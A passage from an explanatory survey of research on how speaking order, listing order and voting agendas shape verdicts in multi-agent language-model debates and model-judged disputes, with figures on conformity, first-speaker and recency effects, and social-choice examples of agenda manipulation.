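The round-robin debates suggested the opposite. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round, because GPT-4.1 agreed with what Claude had said. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude second, only 40% did. Gemini behaved like GPT-4.1. When it spoke second, about 90% of its debates ended in the first round, whichever model spoke first.

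In the synchronous debates, Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed on 66.1% of dilemmas when neither had seen the other's answer. GPT-4.1 agreed with Claude about 24 points more often after reading Claude's reply, while Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 about 26 points less often after reading GPT-4.1's reply. Claude therefore seems to have moved away from the earlier verdict in this pairing rather than simply ignoring it.

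Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran all three models together in each of the six possible speaking orders. The groups reached consensus on almost every dilemma, and when Claude spoke first, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of the dilemmas ended with the other party judged at fault, which is GPT-4.1's most common verdict. This tilt disappeared when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude second, so speaking first was not enough to preserve GPT-4.1's influence. GPT-4.1 also revised its verdict much more often when it spoke directly after Claude.

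A likely explanation is that Gemini repeats the verdicts it reads. When Gemini speaks second, it usually agrees with GPT-4.1's opening verdict before Claude speaks. If Claude speaks second instead, Gemini often reads two conflicting verdicts.

### Inertia and conformity

GPT-4.1 was the most stubborn model in one protocol and the most compliant in the other. To explain this, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the debates. For each reply, it gives every possible verdict a score:

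score(v) = θ + φ + α·(own last verdict was v) + γ_prev·n_prev + γ_within·n_within

- θ is the agent's general liking for verdict v, such as GPT-4.1's tendency to blame the other party.
- φ is how strongly the dilemma itself points to v. If two agents agree only because the case is clear, this term accounts for it.
- α is inertia. It adds to the score of the verdict that the agent gave in the round before.
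- γ_prev is conformity to earlier rounds, multiplied by n_prev, the number of times v appeared in them.
- γ_within is conformity within the round, multiplied by n_within, the number of times v has already appeared in the current round. In a synchronous debate n_within is always zero.

The model turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total over all five verdicts. Adding a given amount to one verdict's score therefore multiplies that verdict's odds by a fixed number, the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

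| Odds ratio | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating its own last verdict | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| Each time a verdict appeared in earlier rounds | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Each time a verdict has appeared in the current round | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

If an agent would otherwise choose a verdict 30% of the time, and one other agent has just given that verdict, the probability rises to about 80% for GPT-4.1 and 69% for Gemini, but only to 31% for Claude. If two agents have just given it, the probability for GPT-4.1 rises to 97%.

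The table also shows why GPT-4.1 behaves differently in the two debate formats. In a synchronous debate, its own last verdict multiplies the odds of repeating that verdict by 8.31, while a single opposing verdict from an earlier round multiplies the odds of adopting that one by only 1.30, so GPT-4.1 hardly ever changes its verdict. When it speaks second in a round-robin debate, it has no earlier verdict of its own in the opening round, and the verdict just before it multiplies the odds of agreement by 9.20. Testing GPT-4.1 only in synchronous debates would therefore suggest that other models' verdicts have little influence on it.

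These numbers can be compared only roughly with the cascade model, because the Reddit debates had five verdicts and no correct answers. With two possible verdicts, hearing someone who is right with probability r multiplies the odds that their verdict is right by r / (1 − r), which is 2.33 for the 70% witnesses above. A factor of 9.20 would be appropriate for a witness who is right 90% of the time, and 5.21 for one who is right 84% of the time. In the cascade example, Ben keeps his own verdict when it conflicts with Anna's, whereas GPT-4.1 usually adopts the verdict given just before its own. This is why a three-agent debate can lose information even though three rational people speaking in turn lose none.

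Such deference also makes unanimity weak evidence. Suppose three agents like GPT-4.1 would each choose a given verdict 30% of the time if they answered independently. All three would then choose it in 2.7% of debates. If they speak in turn, the first still chooses it 30% of the time, the second repeats it with probability 0.80, and the third then repeats it with probability 0.97. All three therefore choose it in about 23% of debates, although the case for it is no stronger.

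Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested how much the estimates depend on the form of the model by comparing versions on AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra terms, where lower is better. Giving each agent its own level of conformity lowered the AIC by about 3,600 compared with using one level for all, so the differences between agents are well supported. Their sizes are less certain. When the researchers allowed each debate to have its own tendency toward particular verdicts, the within-round odds ratio fell to about 6.2 for GPT-4.1, 3.7 for Gemini and 0.8 for Claude. Claude's ratio means it had a slight tendency to move away from the verdict before it. In the 30% example, GPT-4.1 would rise to 73% rather than 80%.

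The researchers repeated the two-agent debates with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model. It blamed the other party in 91% of its opening replies and was about as stubborn as GPT-4.1. Its within-round conformity was negative, with an odds ratio of about 0.5, so its chance of giving a particular verdict would fall from 30% to about 18% if another agent had already given that verdict in the round. Speaking before DeepSeek-V3.2 would therefore be a small disadvantage for an agent hoping to win it over, which suggests that the first speaker's influence depends on who speaks next.

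### Whether later agents adopt the reasons too

If a later agent follows an earlier one because the earlier one made a good argument, the speaking order only brought that argument to its attention. Sachdeva and van Nuenen looked for signs of this by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each reply with up to five of 48 values, such as personal autonomy, honest communication or empathy. They measured the overlap between two replies as the number of shared values divided by the number of values assigned to either.

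In synchronous debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 that began in disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap rose from 0.35 to 0.45. In debates where the two never agreed, it rose only from 0.29 to 0.30. Similarly, in the round-robin debates, Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's appeals to personal liberty when they changed their verdicts.

Agents that end up agreeing also come to give similar reasons. This could result from persuasion or from copying, because an agent that adopts a verdict and then has to defend it will naturally reuse the arguments already made. Telling the two apart would require a debate in which the later agent reads the earlier verdict without its reasons, or the reasons without the verdict.

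Changing the instructions affected the models less than one might expect. Removing the instruction to put the correct verdict before consensus didn't change how often agents revised their verdicts. Giving consensus equal weight made all the models revise more, especially GPT-4.1, though it still revised less than the other two. Sachdeva and van Nuenen say that this didn't raise the rate of consensus, but in their figures the share of failed debates fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for the GPT-4.1 and Gemini pair and from 9.4% to 6.2% for the Claude and GPT-4.1 pair. It rose slightly only for the Claude and Gemini pair. All of these tests used synchronous debates, so they don't show whether instructions can weaken conformity when agents speak in turn.

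The study ran each debate only once, and newer releases have since replaced all three main models. Many of these releases reason at length before they answer, so the odds ratios may not carry over. The gap in conformity between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 already suggests that researchers should measure conformity separately for each model they use.

### Strong and weak agents on factual questions

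The Reddit debates show that speaking order can change verdicts, but not whether it makes them worse. Xu and colleagues could test this because they used 798 questions with known answers, drawn from four collections. Each group had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, and the study used ten pairings. The stronger model was Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, and the weaker ones included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout. Each group discussed a question for four rounds and then decided by majority vote. The stronger agent spoke either before both weaker agents or after them.

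Each model also answered every question alone. On about 45% of the questions, the stronger and weaker models gave different solo answers and the group adopted one of the two. In those cases, the group chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% of the time when it spoke last. In all 40 combinations of pairing and question collection, the rate was higher when the stronger model spoke first.

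Accuracy changed much less. The groups got 68.8% of questions right with the stronger agent first and 66.4% with it last, a difference of 2.3 points before rounding. Accuracy was higher with the stronger agent first in 30 of the 40 combinations, lower in eight and the same in two. In both orders, the groups did better than the stronger model working alone, which got 62.3% right, while the weaker models averaged 41.3%.

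Speaking first added 21 points of influence but only 2.3 points of accuracy. The stronger model's solo advantage, also 21 points, comes entirely from questions on which the two models disagree. If speaking first had won it a representative fifth of those disagreements, accuracy should have risen by about a fifth of 21 points, or 4.4. The actual gain was about half that, so order seems to have mattered most in disagreements where the stronger model had less of an edge or where neither answer was right.

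The effect of order also varied with the difficulty of the questions.

| Question collection | Accuracy, strong agent first | Accuracy, strong agent last | Strong agent prevails when first | Strong agent prevails when last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 85.5% | 84.0% | 81.4% | 73.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 75.0% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 63.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 60.7% | 58.6% | 74.8% | 53.6% |
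| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 54.0% | 49.3% | 81.1% | 45.2% |

Speaking last reduced the stronger agent's influence by 8 points on the easiest collection and 36 on the hardest. Four collections are too few to establish a rule, but position bias also has more effect in close contests. The advantage of speaking first also shrank by about 0.4 points for each extra point in the gap between the models' solo accuracy. Extending that line to two equally capable models would give an advantage of about 29 points, although the study tested no such pairs.

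Xu and colleagues call the effect first-speaker bias, but their design confounds speaking late with facing a majority. When the stronger agent speaks last, it faces two agents who usually agree with each other. When it speaks first, the next agent faces only one opposing answer. The researchers never placed the stronger agent between the two weak ones, which would have helped to separate the two effects. The weak agents are also copies of one model with almost no randomness in their answers, and a rational listener who knew this would count their two answers as roughly one.

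Some studies have found the opposite for finished answers, which gained influence when they appeared later.

### Making the last speaker less agreeable

In one debate in the study, the question was what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked alone, correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, it spoke after two copies of a weaker model that had both chosen the thickness of the key. It immediately adopted their answer, with a similar justification, and never mentioned the shaft. The group kept the wrong answer to the end. Researchers could tell that Gemini had first answered correctly only if they had collected its answer privately before the debate, because the transcript doesn't show it.

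To counter this, Xu and colleagues gave the stronger agent a prompt specifying low agreeableness, one of the Big Five personality traits. The prompt told it to challenge flaws in the other agents' reasoning and to "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided". With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its answer about the shaft, and both weaker agents adopted that answer in the second round.

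When the strong agent spoke last, the prompt raised its influence from 58.8% to 68.4% and the group's accuracy from 66.4% to 68.1% across all the pairings. This recovered a little under half of the influence the agent had lost by speaking last and about 70% of the lost accuracy. Making the stronger agent more agreeable reduced its influence and cut accuracy by 5.1 points. But more influence for the stronger agent did not always make the group more accurate. When the researchers also made the two weak agents highly agreeable, the stronger agent's influence rose further, to 71.4%, but accuracy fell back to 67.2%. The weak agents sometimes had the right answer, and the group did better when they could still argue for it.

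The remedy works because the researchers knew which agent deserved more influence. When they made the weak agents less agreeable instead, accuracy dropped by 2.4 points. In a moral deliberation there is usually no agreed way to identify the stronger agent, and a prompt that makes one agent stubborn may move the verdict toward that agent's existing view. The instruction to wait for strong counter-evidence is also harder to apply when the agents accept the same facts but disagree about how much a promise or a person's savings should count.

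The small change in accuracy seen in factual debates doesn't carry over to moral questions. On factual questions, a group that follows the wrong agent may still lose little accuracy, because both agents can be wrong or the weaker one can happen to be right. On a moral question, nobody can calculate that loss, and we can see only that the answer changed. In the factual debates, the change in who prevailed amounts to about one in ten of all questions.

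The closest test of a stubbornness prompt on moral questions comes from the Reddit debates, where Sachdeva and van Nuenen told agents in a synchronous debate to prioritize convincing their opponent. The agents revised their verdicts less often, and the share of debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 that ended without agreement rose from 9.4% to 18.4%.

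## Speaking last: when the final word carries more weight

An agent that speaks first gives the others a verdict to follow, but speaking last has advantages too. The last-word effect is the extra influence a contribution gains by coming last. It can arise because readers give recent text more weight or because nobody gets to answer. In the Disneyland debate, GPT-4.1 spoke last in every round. If its final reply had misdescribed the man's savings, no other agent would have had a turn left to correct the mistake before a judge read it.

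A speaker can have the advantage of being most recent without the advantage of answering the others, or the reverse. When agents answer at the same time and software pastes their replies into a list, the reply at the bottom is the most recent text, but its author couldn't respond to the others. A lawyer who gives the last closing argument can answer the other side, but if the jury decides a week later, its memory of that argument has had time to fade.

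### Primacy and recency in human audiences

Psychologists call the advantage of coming first primacy and the advantage of coming last recency. In 1925 Frederick Lund had college students read a document on one side of a controversial issue and then one on the other side. The document they read first had more influence, whichever side it took. In 1950 Cromwell found the opposite. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale took up the question in a 1957 book. The encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects* reports that many studies found an advantage for the first speaker, others for the last, and some for neither.

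In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed that whether the first or last argument had more influence could depend on timing. They edited the transcripts of a court case about a defective vaporizer into one block for the plaintiff and one for the other side, then varied the delays. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* reports the results.

| Timing | Result |
|---|---|
| Both sides back to back, judgement at once | no order effect |
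| Both sides back to back, judgement a week later | the side presented first did better |
| A week between the sides, judgement right after the second | the side presented last did better |

Forgetting explains the last row. If people keep 40% of what they heard after a week, those who waited between the two sides would judge with 40% of the first case in mind and nearly all of the second. They did remember much more about the side they heard last. But forgetting doesn't explain the middle row, because both cases had faded for about a week and the first still did better. Miller and Campbell also tested recall, and it didn't account for the primacy effect.

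A language model has the whole transcript in its input and answers without a delay. The closest human condition is the first row, where order made no difference. The human research therefore gives little reason to expect a last-word effect in models, and if they show one, it probably has a different cause.

### Putting the correct answers last

In the *Key Decision-Makers* experiments, Zhang and colleagues studied recency separately from the advantage of replying last. Ten copies of one model answered a question independently. The software then listed their answers, and every agent read the others' answers and replied again. "Truth Last" put the agents whose first answers were correct at the end of the list, and "Truth First" put them at the beginning. The baseline kept the agents in a fixed order regardless of their answers.

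The table shows accuracy after one round of discussion on two kinds of puzzle, one about the order of objects and one about geometric shapes.

| Model | Puzzle | Fixed order | Truth Last | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | object order | 41.2% | 64.0% | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | shapes | 25.2% | 48.0% | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | shapes | 65.2% | 89.6% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | object order | 87.2% | 90.4% | 3.2 |
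| GPT-4o-mini | shapes | 72.2% | 76.0% | 3.8 |
| Qwen-plus | object order | 94.0% | 94.0% | 0 |

The small models gained the most. Stronger models had less room to improve, but that isn't the whole explanation, since GPT-4o-mini got more than a quarter of the shape puzzles wrong and still gained under four points. It may be less sensitive to position. Its ten copies may also have agreed more often, and rearranging the list can only help when some agents are right and others wrong.

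In one sentence of an early version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues mistakenly credit "Truth First" with the significant advantage. They credit "Truth Last" in the next sentence and in their figures, and they corrected the error in the published version.

Truth Last requires knowing the correct answer, so nobody could use it on an open question. The researchers therefore tried a substitute in which the agent whose answer agrees with the most others speaks last. This raised accuracy by 9.6 points for the DeepSeek model on shapes and 8.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B on object order, but by 2 points or less for GPT-4o-mini. The substitute works on puzzles to the extent that popular answers tend to be right. In a moral deliberation, it would give the advantage of speaking last to whichever view already had the most support, and nobody could check whether the verdict had improved.

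Sorting the list also affected how much the agents agreed. Zhang and colleagues measured the spread of the final answers with entropy, which is 0 when all ten agents agree and 0.92 when eight agree and the other two each give a different answer. Truth Last produced the lowest entropy. On the shape puzzles, the 3B model's agents also agreed more under Truth First than under a fixed or random order, but they were right less often. Researchers who treat consensus as a sign of a good moral verdict could therefore increase consensus just by grouping similar replies.

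### Forty answers against forty

The most extreme test used three logic puzzles, each with seven possible answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled 400 answers to each puzzle from Qwen2.5-7B and chose puzzles the model got right about half the time. For each puzzle, they listed 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers in different orders and had the model answer after reading the list. Each figure below comes from 50 replies.

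| Answers in the list, in order | Vintage cars | Fruit prices | Books on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 correct | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 40 correct, then 20 incorrect | 22% | 32% | 8% |
| 40 correct, then 40 incorrect | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| 40 incorrect | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 40 incorrect, then 20 correct | 78% | 96% | 68% |
| 40 incorrect, then 40 correct | 94% | 100% | 78% |

Putting the correct answers last rather than first in a list of the same 80 answers raised accuracy by 94, 96 and 76 points. Later answers had a large effect even when a clear majority favored the earlier view. Zhang and colleagues conclude that 20 opposing agents can produce a 50% change against a base of 40, but ten were nearly enough in their results, where adding ten opposing answers to the end of the list moved accuracy by between 48 and 94 points.

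Most simulated deliberations are much smaller, with three agents who each read two replies. Zhang and colleagues also built lists that alternated between correct and incorrect answers, and the shortest of these are close to this size. After reading one correct answer followed by one incorrect answer, the model was right 6%, 78% and 4% of the time on the three puzzles. A third answer, which was correct, raised this to 94%, 100% and 98%. A fourth, which was incorrect, lowered it to 4%, 60% and 20%. The third answer also created a majority, so recency doesn't explain the whole rise, and results from such short lists depend heavily on the wording of a few answers. But the two sides were tied when accuracy dropped at the fourth answer.

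These puzzles were chosen because a small model was undecided on them. Speaking order, like position bias in judges, has the largest effect when the options are nearly balanced. The smaller gains for GPT-4o-mini suggest that order would affect a stronger model less, though a moral dilemma that left the stronger model equally undecided might produce an effect closer to the one seen here.

### Ten rounds of political argument

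Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, came closer to moral deliberation. They gave one agent a Republican identity, one a Democratic identity and one no political affiliation, and had them debate abortion, climate change, gun violence and illegal immigration. Each agent made an opening statement, took part in ten rounds and made a closing statement. The partisan agents' task was to win over the neutral one. Another model, Mistral 7B, scored the speaker's attitude in each contribution from 1 (strongly disagrees with a statement about the topic) to 7 (strongly agrees).

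The researchers tried all six speaking orders. Order significantly affected average attitudes on three of the four topics, with p-values of 0.00017 for abortion, 0.000035 for climate change and 0.010 for gun violence. Differences this large would be unlikely if order had no effect, but the p-values don't measure how far attitudes moved. In the opening statements and first rounds, all three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened.

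A long debate may therefore wear down an early lead, but in the Reddit debates many groups reached consensus in the first round and stopped, so the first speaker's influence had no time to fade. Length alone may not be enough, since the stronger model in the study by Xu and colleagues kept its first-speaker advantage through four rounds. Unlike the agents in those two studies, the political agents also had assigned identities to return to.

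After this test, Bandaru and colleagues used one order for their main experiments: neutral, Republican, Democrat. They wanted to stop a partisan from setting the tone, but the order also made the Democrat's message the last thing the neutral agent read before each new turn. In those experiments, the neutral agent sided more with the Democrat, and the Republican drifted toward the Democrat's position. The researchers attribute this to bias in the models. That may be right, since earlier work with other models found a similar drift to the left, but a recency effect would push the neutral agent in the same direction. Final attitudes were the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent opened, but that doesn't rule out a recency effect. Testing for one would require an order in which the Republican speaks immediately before the neutral agent.

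The last turn also had an effect that didn't depend on who took it. Bandaru and colleagues compared debates that ended with an announced closing statement with debates whose last turn looked like any other round. They summarised the change with a reversion ratio:

R = (middle − final) / (middle − opening)

Here "middle" is an agent's average attitude score across the middle rounds. The ratio is 0 if the agent's final attitude equals that average, 1 if the agent returns to its opening attitude, and negative if it moves further away from that opening attitude.

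| Agent | Closing statement announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Republican | −2.18 | −0.03 |
| Democrat | 0.09 | 0.07 |

For example, a Republican agent that opened at 6 and averaged 5.5 in the middle rounds would finish at about 4.4 with a ratio of −2.18. Without the announcement it would finish at about 5.5. Averages of such ratios can mislead because when an agent's attitude barely moved during the middle rounds, the ratio's denominator is tiny and a small final shift can produce a huge ratio.

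Bandaru and colleagues attribute the shift to pressure to commit, which they say sends agents back to views they absorbed in training. A simpler possibility is that the agents reported a change of opinion because their instructions mentioned one, since the closing statement was supposed to reflect any change during the debate. Either way, a verdict taken from announced closing statements may differ from one taken from the last ordinary round.

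### When a judge reads both sides

When a judge decides the outcome, the last speaker can have two advantages, because the judge has read their message most recently and the other side has not answered it. Recent studies have only partly separated the effects of the two.

Simultaneous debates remove the advantage of replying last, because each side writes before seeing the other's current argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) presented such debates to model judges in both orders, with the argument for the correct statement listed first or second. The table shows the accuracy of three open-source judges in one of the setups.

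| Judge | Before reading the debate | Correct side listed first | Correct side listed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% |

These judges favoured the side listed first, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. Reading the debate appeared to make all three judges more accurate when the correct side was listed first, and much less accurate when it was listed second. Averaged over both orders, accuracy was 74.1% for Qwen, 70.0% for Llama and 62.1% for Gemma, all lower than before the debate.

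The same researchers cite a 2025 finding that judges favoured the second speaker in sequential debates, where that speaker can answer the first. The advantage of speaking second may therefore come from the chance to reply rather than from position in the text. However, the two results come from different judges, so the models may explain the difference.

Evidence on unanswered arguments also suggests that the final word can carry more weight. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and no opponent replies. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, judging claims about Covid and climate, became more accurate when a consultant argued for the right answer and much less accurate when one argued for the wrong answer. Their accuracy was steadier when two sides debated, although whether the correct side spoke first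 still affected GPT-4o, more than it affected the smaller model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise warns that later one-sided text can lend misleading support to a bad answer or make a judge more inclined to agree. A last speaker's final message is somewhat similar, since it is one-sided and nobody answers it.

Order also affects judges in disputes that depend more on competing arguments than on facts. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal cases after reading arguments for both parties. Reversing the order changed the winner in between 11% and 58% of trials, depending on the model. Eight of the models significantly favoured either the first or the second position, but such preferences did not account for all the reversals. Some of the reversals may be random. The researchers compared them with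 the variation in each model's answers when it read no arguments, and in almost every case order caused substantially more. Repeating each trial with the same arguments in the same order would have been a stronger comparison, because the arguments themselves may make a close case closer.

### Why the first speaker gains in some studies and the last text in others

Xu and colleagues found that the stronger model had more influence when it spoke first, while Zhang and colleagues found that answers had more influence when listed last. One hypothesis is that speaking order changes what later agents write, while listing order changes only how a reader weighs finished texts.

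Agents' habit of adopting the last verdict they read could produce both results. Suppose three agents privately favour three different verdicts, X, Y and Z. Each has an 80% chance of adopting the last verdict it has read, and otherwise gives its own. In a round-robin debate, the first agent chooses X, the second usually copies it, and the third usually copies the second. After one round, X has a majority 80% of the time and Z never does.

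If the three agents instead answer at once, the software lists their verdicts in the order X, Y, Z, and each agent answers again after reading the other two. The first and second agents both read Z last, so Z has a majority 70% of the time and X never does. The agents follow the most recent verdict in both formats. In the round-robin debate this helps the first speaker, whose verdict is the most recent one the second agent has read.

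A tendency to follow recent text fits the estimates from the Reddit debates for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, which followed verdicts from the current round far more than those from earlier rounds, but not for Claude. It also can't explain why some judges favour whatever comes first on the page.

The studies also differ in other ways, any of which could have contributed to the reversal. Zhang and colleagues saw their largest effects in small models solving puzzles, with ten agents and the correct answers grouped together. Xu and colleagues used three agents and larger models, and their stronger model faced two opponents when it spoke last.

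### Reordering a transcript and regenerating it

An experiment could separate the two causes by changing the order in two ways. Suppose researchers run the Disneyland debate many times with Gemini first and GPT-4.1 last, and a judge blames the girlfriend in 40% of the transcripts. They then move GPT-4.1's replies to the top of each round without changing a word, and a fresh copy of the judge reads the edited transcripts. Finally, they run the debate again from the start with GPT-4.1 speaking first.

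| How the judge's transcript was produced | Judge blames the girlfriend (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Original debate, original listing | 40% |
| Original debate, GPT-4.1's replies moved to the top | 45% |
| New debate with GPT-4.1 speaking first | 70% |

In this example, the listing order accounts for 5 of the 30 points, and the other 25 come from the agents writing different things. If moving the replies had produced the whole change, the speaking order would have mattered only because it determined where the texts appeared. A fourth condition, in which the judge reads the new debate in the old listing order, would show whether the effect of position depends on the text.

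Reordering the replies in a round-robin transcript can confuse a judge, because agents refer to one another. GPT-4.1 opened by agreeing with Claude, which might seem odd to a judge who hadn't yet read Claude's reply. Researchers could label each reply with its author and original turn, or run the listing part of the test only on opening replies that the agents wrote independently.

Existing studies each cover part of this design. Zhang and colleagues changed the order in which finished answers were listed. Xu and colleagues regenerated the debates and describe their result as the total effect of speaking order, including any changes in what the agents wrote afterwards. Running both experiments with the same models and dilemmas would show how much of that total effect comes from the new text.

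## Voting on options in sequence: when the agenda picks the winner

The order in which a group votes on options can change the verdict even when no agent changes its mind, whereas the order of speakers and of listed texts works by changing what agents write or how they weigh it. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision, explains the effect of voting order, and its central example has only three voters.

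### A majority that runs in a circle

Suppose three agents have finished discussing the Disneyland dilemma and three verdicts remain. Verdict A is that only the girlfriend is at fault, B is that neither of them is, and C is that both are. Each agent has a sensible reason for how it ranks the verdicts.

| Agent | Ranking, best to worst | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | The man did nothing wrong, and the girlfriend probably did |
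| 2 | B, C, A | The two deserve the same judgement, preferably a kind one |
| 3 | C, A, B | The girlfriend did wrong, and the man probably did too |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, agents 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and agents 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every agent has a consistent ranking, yet the majority's preferences form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

If the group votes on two verdicts at a time and keeps the winner, it can follow three agendas.

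| Agenda | First vote | Second vote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B, winner against C | A wins 2–1 | C beats A 2–1 | Both at fault |
| B against C, winner against A | B wins 2–1 | A beats B 2–1 | Girlfriend at fault |
| A against C, winner against B | C wins 2–1 | B beats C 2–1 | Neither at fault |

The verdict that enters last always wins, because the only verdict that could have beaten it has already lost an earlier vote. The agents don't give more weight to what they read last, so this is not recency bias. Someone who saw only the final vote would see a clear majority for whichever verdict the moderator had put last.

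### Voting with the next vote in mind

These results assume sincere voting, in which each agent votes for whichever of the two verdicts it prefers. Under the agenda "A against B, winner against C", sincere voting ends in C, which agent 1 likes least. A would lose to C in the second vote but B would beat it, so agent 1 does better by voting for B in the first vote than for its favourite, A. Agent 2 already prefers B to A, so B wins the first vote and then beats C.

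This is strategic voting, in which a voter backs a less preferred option now to get a better result at the end. By the same reasoning, C wins when A is saved for last, and A wins when B is saved for last. The agenda still decides the winner, but the verdict that enters last can no longer win. A moderator who wants C to win would put C last if the agents vote sincerely, but A last if they look ahead.

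Barberà and Gerber (2017), in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*, trace the problem of agenda manipulation to a letter that Pliny the Younger wrote in AD 105. The Roman Senate was debating whether to acquit, banish or execute the freedmen of a consul who had died in unclear circumstances. Pliny favoured acquittal and insisted on counting the supporters of each option separately. The senator who had proposed death then dropped his proposal and backed banishment, presumably, Pliny thought, because he feared that acquittal would win.

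Barberà and Gerber compare two ways of voting in sequence when voters look ahead. Under the amendment procedure, the group votes between two options, then between the winner and the next option, and so on until none are left. Under the successive procedure, the group votes on one option at a time and stops as soon as it accepts one. A moderator uses the successive procedure by asking "Do we agree that the girlfriend was at fault?" and raising the other verdicts only if the answer is no.

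With the three rankings above, strategic agents always accept whichever verdict the moderator puts first. If A comes first, rejecting it leads to a vote between B and C, which B wins, so the agents are in effect choosing between A and B, and most prefer A. The same reasoning applies when B or C comes first. Sincere voting is harder to define under this procedure. Agent 3 likes A more than B but less than C, so it could honestly answer yes or no when asked about A.

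Barberà and Gerber show that, whatever the voters' preferences, any option an agenda-setter can make win under the amendment procedure can also win under some agenda with the successive procedure. The reverse is not always true, so the successive procedure gives the agenda-setter at least as many possible winners to choose from, and sometimes more.

An agenda-setter may also choose each proposal as the voting goes along. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) analyses this case with voters who look ahead. Suppose the setter prefers verdict A to B and B to C, the current default is C, and two votes remain. The setter proposes B against C. The agents can foresee that if B passes, A will replace it in the last vote, and that if B fails, the setter will propose B again and win. The first vote is therefore a choice between A and B as the final verdict. Most agents prefer A, so they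 pass B and then replace it with A, which gives the setter its favourite even though no agent voted naively.

The setter is guaranteed to get its favourite from any starting point if no agent's preferences contain ties, the number of rounds is at least the number of options minus one, and for every option other than the favourite there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. Without the last condition, the guarantee fails. For example, a setter who ranks the verdicts A, C, B and starts from C is stuck, because only A would be an improvement and most agents prefer C to A.

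### When the order cannot matter

An option that beats every other option in a majority vote is a Condorcet winner. If there is one and the agents vote sincerely, it wins under every amendment agenda, because it beats the leading option when it enters and then every option that follows. Anesi and Yu (2025), in *No Way Out*, describe this result as one of the field's two familiar lessons. The other is that agenda-setters can generally steer a group towards what they want.

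A small change in one agent's ranking is enough to remove the agenda's influence. If agent 3 ranked the verdicts C, B, A instead of C, A, B, its favourite would still be C, but B would beat both A and C by two votes to one and win under all three agendas.

Barberà and Gerber prove that the same condition applies to strategic voters under both procedures. Order has no effect on the result if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, in a generalised sense that also covers voting rules other than simple majority. Among those rules, simple majority makes order harmless for the largest range of preferences, and raising the threshold never widens that range. But once a majority vote is open to manipulation, no single threshold always gives the agenda-setter the least scope to manipulate, and in some cases a threshold below one half gives the least.

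Requiring unanimity to make a moral verdict safer can backfire. In the group where B is the Condorcet winner, no option beats another unanimously. If an option needs all three votes to defeat the next one on the agenda, the last option therefore wins, whichever it is.

Even when a group has a Condorcet winner, a moderator can change the result by removing options, though not by reordering them. Vannucci (2022), in *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, separates control over an agenda's structure (the sequence of its options) from control over its content (which options are on it). If the moderator leaves "neither at fault" off the list, the same group will find both parties at fault, since C beats A.

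### How often majorities form a circle

Three agents can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle arises only when the agents hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, or the three reversed rankings ACB, CBA and BAC. There are six ways to assign each set to the agents, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. With five options, as in the Reddit debates, three random rankings produce no Condorcet winner 16% of the time.

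*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) reports that the chance of a majority cycle in random rankings approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of options grows. Many of these cycles are harmless because they involve only options that would lose anyway. The order of votes can change the winner when there is no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

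Moral views need not resemble random rankings. In the three-agent cycle, each verdict is some agent's last choice. No cycle could arise if all three agreed that one of the verdicts was not the worst. People often agree in this way when the options lie on a line, such as punishments from lenient to harsh, because someone who wants a harsh punishment will usually prefer a moderate one to a lenient one. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majorities then favour the median voter's preferred option. "Girlfriend at fault", "both at fault" and "man at fault" fit on a line, but "neither at fault" does not, because it differs from "both" in the amount of blame, not in how the blame is divided.

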